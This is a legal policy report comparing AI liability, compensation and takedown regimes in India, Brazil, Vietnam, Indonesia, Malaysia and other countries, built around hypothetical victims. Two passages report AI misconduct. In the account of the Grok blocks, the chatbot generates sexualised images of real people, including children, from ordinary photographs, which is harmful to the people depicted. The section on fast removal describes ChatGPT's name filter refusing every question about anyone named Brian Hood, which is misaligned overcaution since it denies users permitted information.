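In November 2025 the Indian government published the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), written by a committee that the IT ministry had appointed. The committee decided against a separate AI law for now because it thought existing laws, such as those on consumer protection, data and crime, could deal with many of the risks. But it recommended amending the IT Act to clarify how the law classifies AI systems and who is liable for them. It also wrote that section 79 of the Act appears not to protect many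 systems that generate or modify content.

The committee favours "graded" liability, in which a company's responsibility depends on its function, the level of risk and how much care it took. In the triage example, that would probably place more responsibility on a provider that never tested its tool on women than on a developer that had published the model's limits. But a judge could not decide the patient's case with the Guidelines, because they have no rule on who must prove how much care a company took, or on whether she could recover her whole loss from one company if the other is insolvent.

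A central bank committee has proposed that financial regulators tolerate a firm's first or one-off error. Suppose a bank's fraud detector mistakenly freezes a shopkeeper's account for six days. A regulator might reasonably let the bank correct the system without a fine. But the shopkeeper has still lost six days of trade, and sparing the bank a fine should not affect his claim for compensation.

The lawyer Pawan Duggal told DW, the German broadcaster, that companies face no legal consequences for ignoring the Guidelines, and called for a dedicated AI law. In the IndiaMart order, Justice Kapur also called for legislation that would divide liability among developers and users according to their control and participation. The committee proposed a similar division, but Parliament has not yet enacted one.

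### Compensation for leaked data

Indian law is about to give victims less when companies fail to protect their data. Section 43A of the IT Act currently requires a company to compensate people who suffer a loss because it was negligent in protecting sensitive personal data, including medical records. If the triage provider left its database open and somebody used the patient's records to blackmail her, she could claim under this section. She would have to prove negligence, whereas in China the company would have to disprove fault.

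Section 44(2) of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 will delete section 43A. In November 2025, the government began bringing the Act into force in stages and scheduled this provision for May 2027. On that timetable, section 43A still applies in December 2026.

The new Act provides for fines of up to 2.5 billion rupees (roughly 27 million dollars) for failing to protect data, which may well deter companies more than section 43A did. But the fines go to the state, and the Act gives the patient no right to compensation. It also bars civil courts from hearing matters that the new Data Protection Board can decide, so the company would probably object if she sued for negligence instead.

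### Brazil's ruling on Article 19

Brazil's internet law of 2014, the Marco Civil da Internet, originally gave platforms stronger protection than India's section 79 did. Under Article 19, a platform was liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a specific court order to remove it. Article 21 made an exception for sexual images published without consent, which a platform had to remove once the victim notified it.

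In one of the two cases that changed this, users of Google's Orkut had created a community to insult a teacher. According to *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros*, from the Supreme Court (STF), a court ordered the platform to delete the community and pay compensation, and the platform appealed on the ground that it had obeyed the order. On 26 June 2025 the STF held by eight votes to three that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional because it did too little to protect fundamental rights and democracy. The STF wrote rules to apply until Congress legislates. It settled their final wording unanimously on 17 June 2026, according to Itabira Online, a local news site.

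The consolidated text by the reporting judge, Toffoli, in *Proposta consolidada*, has different rules for different kinds of content.

| Content posted by users | When the platform is liable |
|---|---|
| Defamation and insults | If it disobeys a court order |
| Most other crimes and unlawful acts | If it leaves the content up after notice, unless it shows reasonable doubt that the content was unlawful |
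| Paid advertisements, boosted posts and artificially spread content | Even without notice, unless it proves that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time |
| A closed list of grave crimes, including terrorism, child sexual abuse and encouraging suicide | If it fails to remove the content immediately and this results from a systemic failure |

The rule on advertisements presumes fault. A platform paid to show a fraudulent investment scheme to 200,000 people has had a chance to examine the advertisement, so it is reasonable to make the platform explain itself. For grave crimes, the claimant has to prove a systemic failure by showing that the platform lacked adequate measures to prevent or remove such content. Under the text, the standard for adequacy is the highest level of safety that current technology allows for that kind of service. One overlooked post does not prove a systemic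 failure and comes under the ordinary notice rule instead.

Defamation victims gained the least. A teacher in the same position today would generally still need a court order before the platform became liable, though the platform may choose to remove the insults after she complains. She does gain some protection if the insults are reposted, because once a court has ruled against a post, all social networks must remove identical copies after notice, without a new judgment for each.

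### What the Brazilian ruling means for AI services

The ruling covers content "generated by third parties". A chatbot's own false accusation does not fit that description well, so its provider would struggle to insist on a court order before it can be held liable. The ruling also excludes strict liability, but only where judges apply its rules, so a victim of the chatbot's own output can still argue for strict liability under the Consumer Defence Code. The teacher may therefore have a stronger claim over a sentence that a chatbot showed to one parent than over a post that thousands of people read on a social network.

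The 2025 wording caused some confusion because its presumption of liability for artificial distribution networks included the words "chatbot ou robôs" in brackets, as an analysis by the free-expression group Artigo 19 (2025) shows. In context, the phrase meant automated accounts that spread posts, not assistants that answer questions. The 2026 text drops it and refers to artificial mechanisms for spreading unlawful content. If a company ran 5,000 AI-written accounts to promote a fake cure, the presumption could still apply to the platform that carries them, but it would not apply to an ordinary conversation with an assistant.

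If a user makes a fake nude picture with one company's tool and posts it on another's network, the victim can pursue both companies. The STF's rules protect the network from liability until it receives notice. The toolmaker did not host the post, so the victim's dispute with it would be about whether its service was defective or its safeguards inadequate.

### Does fast removal protect victims?

The case for short deadlines is strongest for intimate images. If a fake video starts with 100 views and the number doubles every three hours, it will have 200 views when a platform removes it after three hours, but more than 400,000 if the platform takes 36 hours. Views seldom grow so steadily in practice. In either case, compensation two years later cannot undo the exposure. The victim may also be unable to find the person who made the video, which leaves only the platform able to help.

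Indian officials make much the same argument. One told Business Standard (*Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms*, 2026) that speed matters with deepfakes, and that most victims currently need the police or a court to get one removed. The official said the government would probably propose letting victims go directly to the platform. This is puzzling, because the rules in force since February already set a two-hour deadline for acting on complaints about nude or morphed images. Either the rule works badly or the official overlooked it.

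The government is also considering withdrawing the general immunity from platforms that use algorithms to rank or promote posts. The talks are preliminary, and the change would require amending the IT Act. The opinion article *Social media users also need a safe harbour* (Sahasrabuddhe, 2026) supports revisiting an immunity that dates from the era of bulletin boards. There is a good argument for withdrawing immunity when a platform actively recommends a fraud to people likely to fall for it, but withdrawing it for all ranked content would make nearly every social network answerable for nearly every post.

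Critics reply that a platform facing a deadline will delete a post before establishing whether it is unlawful. Suppose a platform in Brazil thinks a complaint has a one in ten chance of being justified, and that losing a lawsuit would cost it 20,000 reais. Keeping the post has an expected cost of 2,000 reais, while deleting it loses a few centavos in advertising revenue. For the grave crimes on the STF's list, a user whose lawful post is removed can ask a court to restore it, but the platform owes no compensation. For most other unlawful content, the reasonable-doubt exception reduces the pressure to delete, although a platform has to pay someone to analyse the post before it can rely on the exception.

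Some experimental evidence supports the critics. In 2011 Rishabh Dara, a researcher working with the Centre for Internet and Society in Bangalore, sent deliberately flawed removal notices to seven online services. Six removed more than the notices justified. The sample was tiny, and the experiment predates *Shreya Singhal*, which allowed platforms to ignore most private complaints. But the result is still relevant because the two-hour rule makes private complaints urgent again for one class of content.

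The recent evidence consists mostly of disputes. India's automated removal mandate has led to a surge of restrictions on Meta's platforms, according to Sinha (2026) in *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court*. In November 2026 Manu Jain, an official of the opposition Youth Congress, challenged the mandate in the Delhi High Court. His petition alleges that Meta used the name and photographs of Rahul Gandhi, a leading opposition politician, as keywords for blocking posts (Jha, 2026, *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court*). The legal news service LiveLaw has asked the same court to restore two Instagram videos that reported on Supreme Court proceedings (LiveLaw, 2026). In the Bombay High Court, the comedian Kunal Kamra is challenging the blocking rules and Sahyog, a government portal for sending removal notices. The government had not filed its reply by mid-July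 (Benwal, 2026, *Bombay High Court Gives Centre Till July 29 To Respond*).

These are allegations, and platforms also delete lawful posts for their own reasons. Still, two videos about court hearings do not seem to resemble the abuse the government cites to defend fast removal. A fair test would be to have independent lawyers judge whether each post in a random sample of removed posts was unlawful, then compare the error rate before and after the deadline changed. The STF's rules require platforms to publish annual reports on removal notices, which could supply part of the data in Brazil.

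Governments can also use the threat of removing immunity for political ends. In August 2026 an Indian parliamentary committee warned Meta that it could lose its safe harbour if Mark Zuckerberg did not apologise for briefly removing a video by the prime minister (Hindustan Times, *Meta warned of ‘safe harbour’ protection loss over Modi reel row*, 2026). Two weeks later, the government told the company that it would have no safe harbour for child sexual abuse material (Hindustan Times, *No safe harbour in case of child sexual abuse content*, 2026). The second warning protects children, but the first gives a platform reason to treat a powerful politician's posts more gently than other people's.

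The evidence supports short deadlines much better for some content than for the rest. A reviewer can usually recognise a sexual image of a named person who says she never consented, and context seldom makes it lawful. Defamation depends on whether a statement is true, which is hard to establish in three hours. Brazil's court made this distinction when it kept the court-order rule for defamation. India's three-hour deadline also covers defamation and contempt of court, and an official's notice can trigger it without a judge.

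AI services can overreact by refusing to answer. This is less visible than deleting a video, whose author can notice and complain, as LiveLaw did. In December 2024 the technology site Ars Technica reported that ChatGPT broke off whenever its answer would have included certain names. One was Brian Hood, the Australian mayor who had considered suing over the false bribery story. The filter stopped ChatGPT from repeating the accusation, but it also prevented users from asking about his work as mayor, or about anyone else called Brian Hood.

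## Making the operator pay first: Vietnam's AI law and other new statutes

People harmed by an AI system usually know which organisation used it. The patient in the triage example can name the clinic that sent her home, but she may never learn who sold the software or trained the model. A legislator can therefore let victims claim from the deployer, which is also nearby. The deployer then seeks recourse from the provider or developer, and the companies settle the question of fault among themselves.

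Vietnam has adopted, for high-risk AI, a version of a scheme in which the deployer is strictly liable to the victim and can then seek to recover the money from the provider. This scheme benefits the victim most, because she is compensated without waiting for anyone to explain the error. The deployer is also better placed than she is to pursue the provider, since it has the contract and the maintenance records. But if it can't recover the money, the deployer bears the loss.

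### Article 29 of Vietnam's AI law

Vietnam's National Assembly passed the AI law on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. Article 29 of the official text, Quốc hội's *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), contains the compensation rules.

Under Vietnam's AI law, anyone who breaks the rules on AI and causes damage must pay compensation under existing civil law, in addition to any fine or criminal penalty. The law also creates a new claim. When a high-risk system causes damage despite being managed, operated and used according to the rules, the deployer must compensate the victim.

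Suppose a surgical robot in a private hospital in Da Nang damages a nerve in a man's hand. The staff were trained, the maintenance was up to date and the surgeon followed the manual. That evidence could defeat his claim under a fault rule, but under Article 29 the hospital has to pay anyway.

He would probably still have to show that the robot caused the injury. Surgeons working by hand also damage nerves, and Article 29 has no rule for separating the robot's errors from the ordinary risks of an operation. If a court required him to show only that the injury happened during robotic surgery, the hospital would in effect insure every such patient against complications.

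The article refers to damage in general, so it may also cover financial loss. If a bank's automated system wrongly refused a business a loan, the business could try to claim its lost profit, even if the bank had followed every rule. Proving that profit would be difficult, but the business would not have to prove carelessness.

Under the law, a deployer must control the AI system, and private, non-commercial users do not count as deployers. A hospital clearly controls a robot in its operating theatre. A bank that sends customers' applications to a model on a foreign company's servers could argue that the foreign company controls the system. But the bank chose to rely on the model's answers, and if that did not count as control, deployers could avoid the rule by renting software instead of installing it.

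The condition that people followed the rules creates another difficulty. If the robot's provider had neglected its duty to manage risks, the hospital might argue that the system was not managed properly, so the strict rule does not apply and the patient must sue the provider under ordinary civil law. The patient would then be worse off because a company had broken the law. A court could avoid this result by reading the condition to mean that compliance is no defence for the deployer, rather than that the victim must prove compliance, but Article 29 does not settle the point.

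### Exceptions and hacking

The deployer does not have to pay under the strict rule if the victim's intentional fault was the sole cause of the damage. A patient who grabbed the robot's arm to injure himself would get nothing. A patient who carelessly moved his hand would keep his claim, although the Civil Code could reduce his compensation to account for the part of the damage he caused. The deployer is also exempt in cases of force majeure or emergency, unless the law provides otherwise.

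Force majeure means an external event that nobody could foresee or overcome despite taking all necessary measures. An earthquake that shakes the operating theatre could qualify. A hospital would have a weaker argument that an unpredictable output from the robot's model is force majeure, because the output comes from the system itself. If unpredictability were an excuse, the strict rule would not protect victims in the cases where they need it most.

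If an outsider hacks an AI system, however, the hacker must pay for the harm, whatever the system's risk level. A deployer or provider is jointly liable only if it was at fault for letting the attack succeed. For example, if the hospital never changed the robot's factory password and the provider left a known security flaw open for four months, the patient could claim his whole loss from either of them.

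If both had taken proper care, only the hacker would be liable. Victims of cyberattacks can seldom identify the attacker, let alone collect damages from him, so the patient would probably bear the loss. A hospital facing a strict liability claim therefore has a reason to blame a hacker. It should have to support this with evidence, since the hospital, not the patient, has the robot's logs.

### The Civil Code model

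Most of Article 29 follows Article 601 of Vietnam's Civil Code, which covers "sources of extreme danger" such as motor vehicles, power lines, explosives and wild animals. Under Article 601, the owner, or the person to whom the owner has transferred possession and use, must pay compensation even when not at fault. Both articles make the same exceptions for harm the victim caused intentionally, force majeure and emergencies, and take the same basic approach to outsiders who unlawfully take control.

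VietNamNet reported that an earlier draft of the AI law would have treated damage from high-risk AI as damage from a source of extreme danger, and that both providers and operators could have been liable without fault. The National Assembly dropped this wording and placed strict liability on the deployer alone. As a result, the injured patient can hold only the hospital strictly liable, which would matter if the hospital were insolvent.

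He may still have a claim against the provider on another basis, such as a breach of the AI law or a defect in the robot. *Civil Tort Liability for AI-Induced Harm* notes that Vietnam's product liability rules still focus on tangible goods. They fit a robot much better than a credit model.

The same article, published in July 2026, says Vietnam has no explicit rules for dividing liability among developers, deployers and operators. Article 29 had already set some such rules for high-risk systems. The description is accurate for other systems, where victims depend mainly on general civil law.

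Article 585 of the Civil Code also allows a court to reduce compensation if the person liable was not at fault, or was only careless, and the damage is too large for that person's means. If this applies to claims under the AI law, a deployer with few assets, such as a rural clinic, could ask to pay less than a city hospital would for the same injury. If the court agreed, the patient would bear the rest of the loss.

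### The list of high-risk systems

The strict rule covers far fewer systems than the law's general definition of high risk suggests. That definition includes any system that may cause significant harm to life, health or lawful rights. The prime minister must also issue a list, and the first one, Decision 33, took effect on 15 August 2026. It contains 46 systems, according to Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026). Of these, 31 are in transport, seven concern ethnic and religious affairs, three are in education, two each are in healthcare and banking, and one is in litigation.

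Both healthcare entries on the list concern surgery, so the clinic's triage tool is not included, even though a wrong ranking can kill. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) emphasises that inclusion in the list is decisive. The triage patient could reply that the tool meets the definition in the law, which ranks above the prime minister's decision. According to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Danh mục hệ thống trí tuệ nhân tạo có rủi ro cao* (2026), the decision's criteria repeat that definition. But the law expressly tasks the prime minister with drawing up the list, so the patient would probably have to rely on the Civil Code and show that the clinic had done something wrong.

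A short list makes it easier for companies to know which rules apply to them. It also leaves out new kinds of system until the government updates it, and in the meantime people harmed by those systems cannot bring a no-fault claim.

Existing systems in healthcare, education and banking have until 1 September 2027 to comply with the law, and those in other sectors have until 1 March 2027. The transitional article postpones "compliance obligations" and does not mention compensation. A patient injured by an older robot in December 2026 could therefore argue that the hospital's duty to compensate already applies. The hospital would answer that its use of the robot cannot be judged against rules that do not yet bind it.

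### Who bears a loss of one billion dong

Suppose the patient's damaged hand costs him one billion dong (about 38,000 dollars) in treatment and lost earnings. He claims that amount from the hospital under Article 29, and the hospital pays. The hospital then asks the robot's provider to reimburse it.

The Vietnamese text allows the deployer to seek reimbursement from the provider, the developer or other parties "nếu có thỏa thuận giữa các bên" (if the parties have an agreement). Viet Nam News' *Law No. 134/2025/QH15 On Artificial Intelligence*, an English translation that cites the Official Gazette, keeps this condition. The government's own translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), makes reimbursement "subject to any agreement between the parties", which could mean the hospital has a right to reimbursement unless a contract limits it. But that translation is marked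 for reference only, and the Vietnamese wording gives the hospital no right of recourse under this article without an agreement.

If the provider is a solvent Vietnamese company that promised full reimbursement, it ends up paying the full 1 billion dong. If the contract caps reimbursement at 300 million dong, the hospital bears the other 700 million. If the contract does not mention reimbursement, the hospital might still sue the provider on the ground that the robot was not of the promised quality, but it would have to prove a breach of contract.

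If the provider is abroad, has no assets in Vietnam and ignores the hospital's letters, even a promise of full reimbursement is worthless unless the hospital can enforce it abroad.

| Provider and contract | Patient receives | Hospital bears | Provider bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Vietnam, full reimbursement | 1 billion | 0 | 1 billion |
| In Vietnam, reimbursement capped | 1 billion | 700 million | 300 million |
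| In Vietnam, no promise to reimburse | 1 billion | 1 billion, unless it proves a breach of contract | 0 |
| Abroad and out of reach, full reimbursement | 1 billion | 1 billion | 0 |

The scheme's main advantage is that the patient receives the same amount each time, if the hospital can pay. The provider's share ranges from all of it to none, even though the robot and the injury are the same.

The law makes foreign providers somewhat easier to pursue. Those that supply high-risk systems in Vietnam need a legal contact point there, and those whose systems must be certified need a commercial presence or an authorised representative. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) notes that Decree 142, which implements the law, leaves it unclear how the second requirement applies to services supplied from abroad. A contact point lets the hospital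 deliver its demand but does not provide funds to pay it.

Recourse against the developer is harder still. The hospital normally has a contract with the provider but not with the developer that trained the robot's model. The provider would have to pay the hospital and then claim from the developer under a separate contract. If any of these contracts lacks a reimbursement clause, the party that has already paid may have to bear the loss.

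### Kazakhstan, Taiwan and Russia

Other recent statutes do less for victims. Kazakhstan's general AI law, signed in November 2025, took effect in January 2026. It sorts systems by risk and sets duties for their owners and operators. It appears to rely on the existing Civil Code for compensation rather than create a separate claim.

The Kazakh code still gives victims some protection. It generally presumes fault, so defendants have to prove that they were not to blame. It also imposes strict liability for especially dangerous activities and for defective goods and services that people buy as consumers. A clinic's patient could argue that the triage was a defective service. The code also lets someone who pays for harm that another person caused recover the money from that person, whereas Vietnam's Article 29 requires an agreement.

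Taiwan's legislature passed its AI Basic Act in December 2025. The Act requires the government to clarify who is responsible for high-risk applications and to set up remedies, compensation or insurance. It leaves the details to later measures, so a victim cannot base a claim on the Act alone.

Until those measures exist, the outcome in Taiwan depends on whom the victim sues. The Civil Code presumes fault when someone's business activities or tools create a danger to others, which might cover a factory that uses AI to control its machines. But the Medical Care Act makes medical institutions liable for treatment only if they acted intentionally or negligently. The triage patient might have a stronger claim against the software provider, because the Consumer Protection Act makes businesses strictly liable for unsafe goods and services and protects third parties as well as customers. A court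 may reduce the damages if the business proves it was not negligent.

Russia's State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed AI legislation in July 2026, but the legislation's effect on compensation is too unclear to compare with Vietnam's Article 29. The older rules for experimental legal regimes, Russia's version of regulatory sandboxes, are clearer. Amendments passed in 2024 require companies that test AI under such a regime to insure their liability for harm to other people's life, health or property. When a test causes such harm, a commission investigates the circumstances.

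These amendments add an insurer with money to pay claims, but they do not create a new basis for liability. A person injured by a delivery robot during a test would still claim under Russia's Civil Code, which, like Kazakhstan's, presumes fault and imposes strict liability for some activities. Brazil's bill would also keep companies liable for harm during supervised tests. The Russian insurance duty covers only companies in an experimental regime, so someone injured by an ordinary commercial system cannot count on it.

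### Small deployers and large developers

The main objection to making deployers pay first is that a small local organisation can end up insuring a large foreign one. A hospital that earns two billion dong a year would lose half of that in compensation for the injured hand, while the robot's provider might earn as much in a few minutes. If the provider's standard contract excludes reimbursement, a small hospital is unlikely to be able to change it. The provider then has less reason to pay for further testing, even though only the provider or developer can correct the software.

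Supporters of deployer liability can reply that the hospital chose the robot and decided which patients it would operate on. *Civil Tort Liability for AI-Induced Harm* proposes to treat an organisation as an operator if it benefits from a system and has meaningful control over it. The signs of control are the power to change the system's settings, monitor its results, add safeguards or decide where to use it. The hospital would be an operator under this test, but a provider that monitors the robot remotely and updates its software might be one too. The test therefore supports making the hospital liable, but not as the only strictly liable party. The article argues that responsibility should fall on those best able to prevent harm and absorb its cost, and warns against excessive burdens on small firms.

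Another reply is that contracts can shift the cost back to the provider. Hospitals can refuse to buy a robot unless the provider promises to reimburse them, and a provider confident in its product can offer that promise to win customers. This works when several providers compete or a large hospital group negotiates, but it works badly when one company sells the only suitable system or the buyer doesn't read the liability clause until after an accident.

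Legislators could improve this arrangement without changing the victim's claim. They could give deployers a statutory right of recourse against the provider when a defect in the system caused the harm, and bar large providers from excluding that right in standard contracts. In the example, the hospital would still pay the patient first, but a Vietnamese provider would then have to reimburse it if a defect caused the harm, even if their contract did not mention reimbursement. The hospital would still have difficulty collecting a judgment from a foreign provider without assets in Vietnam.

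Insurance can cover that gap. Vietnam's AI law encourages but does not require providers and deployers to buy liability insurance or provide some other financial guarantee. Suppose 400 hospitals each have a 1 in 200 chance per year of causing an injury with damages of one billion dong. Together they can expect two such injuries a year, so the annual premium for each would be five million dong plus a share of the insurer's costs and profit, which even a small hospital could probably afford.

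The calculation assumes that accidents happen independently, but AI errors may not. If one faulty update injured a patient at 60 of the hospitals in the same week, the claims would total 60 billion dong, as much as the insurer expected to pay in 30 years. The insurer might therefore exclude software errors or cap its total payments. Compulsory insurance would give more deployers cover, but legislators would also have to set a minimum amount and decide who pays when the claims from one error exceed the cover.

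An insurer that has paid 60 claims would have the money and a strong reason to pursue the provider, but it usually takes over only the rights its customer had. If the hospitals' contracts don't provide for reimbursement, the insurer may have no recourse under Article 29 either.

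## Orders and blocks by regulators: Indonesia and Malaysia

A Vietnamese hospital that has paid an injured patient can do little if a foreign robot company ignores its letters, but a government can cut the company off from every customer in the country without a claimant, a judgment or local assets to seize.

Governments usually act in stages. They first require a company to register or get a licence, which makes it identify itself and accept local duties. If its service then causes harm, the regulator can order the company to remove material or add safeguards, and may fine it for refusing. As a last resort, the regulator tells internet providers to block the service.

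Indonesia's Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020 requires private online services, including foreign ones with Indonesian users, to register with the communications ministry, which can block those that don't. The Malaysian news agency Bernama reported that 3,805 had registered by late January 2026. The ministry had also sent 61 warning letters, and most of the recipients, including OpenAI, had since registered. Fines are a weaker threat than blocking, since the ministry fined X less than 5,000 dollars over pornographic content in October 2025, while a block would cut the company off from a country of about 285 million people.

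Malaysia has required social networks and messaging services with at least eight million Malaysian users to hold a licence since January 2025. Its Online Safety Act, in force since 1 January 2026, requires licensed services to reduce their users' exposure to harmful content, with penalties of up to RM10 million (roughly 2.5 million dollars). The regulator, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), can also use the Communications and Multimedia Act of 1998. Section 233 of that Act makes it a crime to send obscene or grossly offensive material online with intent to harass or annoy someone, and another section requires licensed internet providers to help prevent offences.

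### What an Indonesian victim could claim

Regulators' powers to issue orders and block services don't compensate anyone, so a victim who wants compensation has to bring her own claim. This would apply, for example, to a woman in Surabaya who discovers that a stranger has used a chatbot's image tool to turn her holiday photograph into a nude picture.

Under Article 1365 of Indonesia's Civil Code, a person whose unlawful act causes damage through their fault must pay for it. Courts treat a breach of ordinary care as unlawful, so a claimant doesn't need a statute on AI. She must prove that the AI company was at fault, for example because it released its tool without a filter for pictures of real people, and that this caused her harm.

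Article 1367 extends liability to harm caused by employees and by things under a person's supervision. In the triage example, the clinic would be liable for harm caused by a careless nurse. The patient could also argue that the software was a thing under the clinic's supervision. It is unclear whether a court would treat software as a "thing", or would still excuse a clinic that had supervised it well.

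The Consumer Protection Law of 1999 is more favorable to claimants. Article 19 requires businesses to compensate consumers for losses caused by their goods or services, and Article 28 makes the business prove that it was not at fault. Because the law covers services, it matters much less whether software is a product. The law also defines a consumer as someone who uses a good or service, without mentioning payment. An Indonesian who stopped taking heart medicine on a free chatbot's advice could therefore argue that the law protects him, whereas the Indian in the same position might lose at the outset. But the woman in Surabaya never used the image tool, so she is probably not a consumer of it.

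The Personal Data Protection Law of 2022 suits her case better because a recognisable photograph is personal data. Article 12 lets people sue for compensation when someone processes their data unlawfully, but leaves the procedure to a government regulation. The law firm ABNR's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the government was still preparing the implementing regulation in August 2026. She could ask a court to apply ordinary civil procedure in the meantime, but the company would probably object that her claim was premature.

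### Electronic agents

Indonesia's Electronic Information and Transactions Law (the ITE Law) has contained a rule since 2008 that seems well suited to AI. The law defines an "electronic agent" as part of an electronic system that a person operates to act on electronic information automatically. Article 21 makes the agent's operator responsible for all the legal consequences of electronic transactions carried out through the agent, unless the operator proves force majeure or fault by the system's user.

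Under this rule, if a bank's AI assistant moves a customer's savings into the wrong fund, the customer can hold the bank responsible without finding out why the model made the mistake. The bank can't blame the software as an independent third party. The rule might also have helped Liang, who could not enforce a chatbot's promise in Hangzhou, partly because the court did not treat the chatbot as the company's agent. In Indonesia, he could argue that Article 21 assigns an electronic agent's acts to its operator, but the provider would deny that a sentence in a chat was a transaction.

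That objection is much stronger outside commerce. The ITE Law defines an electronic transaction as a *legal act* performed by computer, such as making a contract or a payment. Neither a fake nude picture nor a wrong ranking in a triage queue is a legal act in this sense, so Article 21 helps mainly with bad purchases and unauthorised transfers. The woman in Surabaya would have to rely on the Civil Code or data protection law instead.

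No reported Indonesian judgment appears to have used any of these provisions to compensate someone for harm caused by AI. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026) confirms that Indonesia has no specific law on the use of AI, so companies get little guidance from elsewhere. A 2023 ministerial circular sets out ethical values for AI but contains only general guidelines.

### The unsigned AI regulations

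Indonesia's government has been preparing two presidential regulations, one on AI ethics and one setting out a national AI roadmap for 2026 to 2029. In June 2026 both drafts were with the State Secretariat, which prepares documents for the president (Juwita, *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch*, 2026). In late July the deputy communications minister, Nezar Patria, said that they had passed ministry review and were awaiting the president's approval, and that an AI law would follow (MLex, *Indonesia to pursue AI law after presidential regulation lays groundwork*, 2026). Three months later the government was still working on the regulations. In a statement on 30 October, Nezar warned against rules that become "overly burdensome" and named the ITE Law and the data protection law as the current safeguards (Antara News, *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance,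 healthcare*, 2026).

The ethics draft covers the chain from suppliers of training data to developers, providers, operators and users. Fitrianggraeni and Putri explain in a commentary that the draft places the main responsibility for reducing harm on ministries and "sector actors", its term for the businesses in that chain. The draft does not divide compensation among them.

Mondaq, a website that publishes law firms' articles, has a detailed account of the draft as it stood on 27 January 2026. The draft sorts AI into three levels of risk. Real-time face recognition in public without a legal basis, for example, is an unacceptable risk. The high-risk level covers systems that use health data or significantly affect healthcare, jobs or access to finance, and would include the triage tool. Businesses would assess their own systems, including for bias, and ministries would pass complaints on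 to the company concerned. The draft has no full system of licences or penalties, and it would give organisations two years to prepare.

The provider's self-assessment could still help the triage patient prove fault under Article 1365 if it recorded that the tool worked less well for women. But a company that expects its assessment to be used in court has a reason to write a vague one.

The wording may also change before the president signs. In September, civil society groups proposed amendments on how people should report AI incidents (EngageMedia's *Usulan Perubahan dan atau Penambahan Kelompok Masyarakat Sipil untuk Pelaporan Insiden KA* (2026)). Wahyudi Djafar, an analyst who wrote parts of the roadmap, told Reuters that Meta, IBM and Microsoft had also contributed to it (Reuters' *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programmes* (2026)).

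A full AI law is further away. On 17 November, Commission I of Indonesia's House of Representatives asked for an AI bill to go on the 2027 legislative programme. The chair of the House's legislation body replied that the bill could go on the short-term list only if the required academic study was ready, and that it would otherwise go on the medium-term list (Putra, 2026, *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027*).

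### The Grok blocks

Around the turn of 2026, users of X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in ordinary photographs. Grok often produced the images, including some of children, and they appeared publicly on X.

Malaysia's regulator, the MCMC, demanded technical safeguards and better control of content in notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January. X replied on 7 and 9 January, relying mainly on its system for user complaints. The MCMC considered this inadequate because it did not address the risks in Grok's design and operation, according to the technology site SoyaCincau (2026). The objection is a good one, because a complaint system, unlike a filter, cannot prevent an image from being generated. On 11 January the MCMC restricted access to Grok, citing repeated misuse and the risk of breaches of section 233.

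Indonesia had become the first country to block the chatbot a day earlier. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok* gives the legal basis as Article 9 of Ministerial Regulation 5, which requires providers to ensure that their systems do not contain or help spread prohibited material. Alexander Sabar, the official who supervises online services, said that Grok had no effective safeguards against making pornography from real photographs of Indonesian residents. He described the harm as psychological, social and reputational (Michigan Public (2026)). A civil court could award damages for much the same harm, but the ministry's order only stopped the service and summoned X to explain itself.

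xAI had already limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers on 8 January, as Reuters' *Indonesia temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images* (2026) notes. This made abusers easier to identify, but a subscriber could still undress a stranger. On 14 January X announced a broader change. It said it would stop Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for subscribers as well, and would block the generation of such pictures in countries where they were illegal.

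Malaysian officials met X's representatives on 21 January and restored access two days later, after X confirmed it had put the required safeguards in place (Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026)). Indonesia restored access on 1 February, when X gave a written commitment to obey Indonesian law. Sabar said X had introduced several layers of protection, which the ministry would keep checking, and called the commitment "not the end of the supervision process" (APSN (2026)).

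Neither regulator announced any payment to the people in the pictures, and no court in either country is reported to have awarded one. The MCMC appointed solicitors to begin legal proceedings against the companies but did not specify what kind. Even a successful prosecution would not normally compensate the victims.

India and Brazil put pressure on X without blocking Grok. On 2 January, India's IT ministry warned X about its safe harbour and gave it 72 hours to report back. Indian officials later said that X had removed about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts. In Brazil, the data protection authority, the consumer office and federal prosecutors issued joint recommendations on 20 January, then stricter orders in February because they considered X's response inadequate. Brazil had gone further in 2024, when its Supreme Court blocked all of X for more than five weeks because the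 company had disobeyed court orders and had no legal representative in the country. Officials, rather than a judge, ordered the blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia. None of these measures compensated the people whose photographs users had altered.

### Speed and its price

Malaysia's regulator obtained a promise of new safeguards less than three weeks after its first notice. In that time, a lawsuit would barely have got past serving papers on the foreign company. A block also works when no victim can afford to sue or wants to show the picture to a judge. It threatens a foreign company's access to local customers, which the company can't protect by holding its money abroad. That threat may also discourage companies from moving risky services to countries with weak liability rules.

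It is harder to know how much these blocks achieved. xAI's first restriction came before either of them. The broader change followed within days, but regulators in Britain, India and the European Union were also pressing the company at the time. Indonesia and Malaysia may have hastened the change, or X may have been preparing it anyway. Users could still reach Grok through a virtual private network, which makes a connection appear to come from another country, and the blocks did not remove pictures already in circulation.

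People who had done nothing wrong also lost the service. A shopkeeper in Bandung who used Grok to write product descriptions was without it for 22 days. A block can do much more harm when people depend on the service. In July 2022 Indonesia blocked PayPal, Yahoo and the game shop Steam because they had not registered. Freelancers could not reach their money in PayPal, so the ministry temporarily reopened it to let them make withdrawals.

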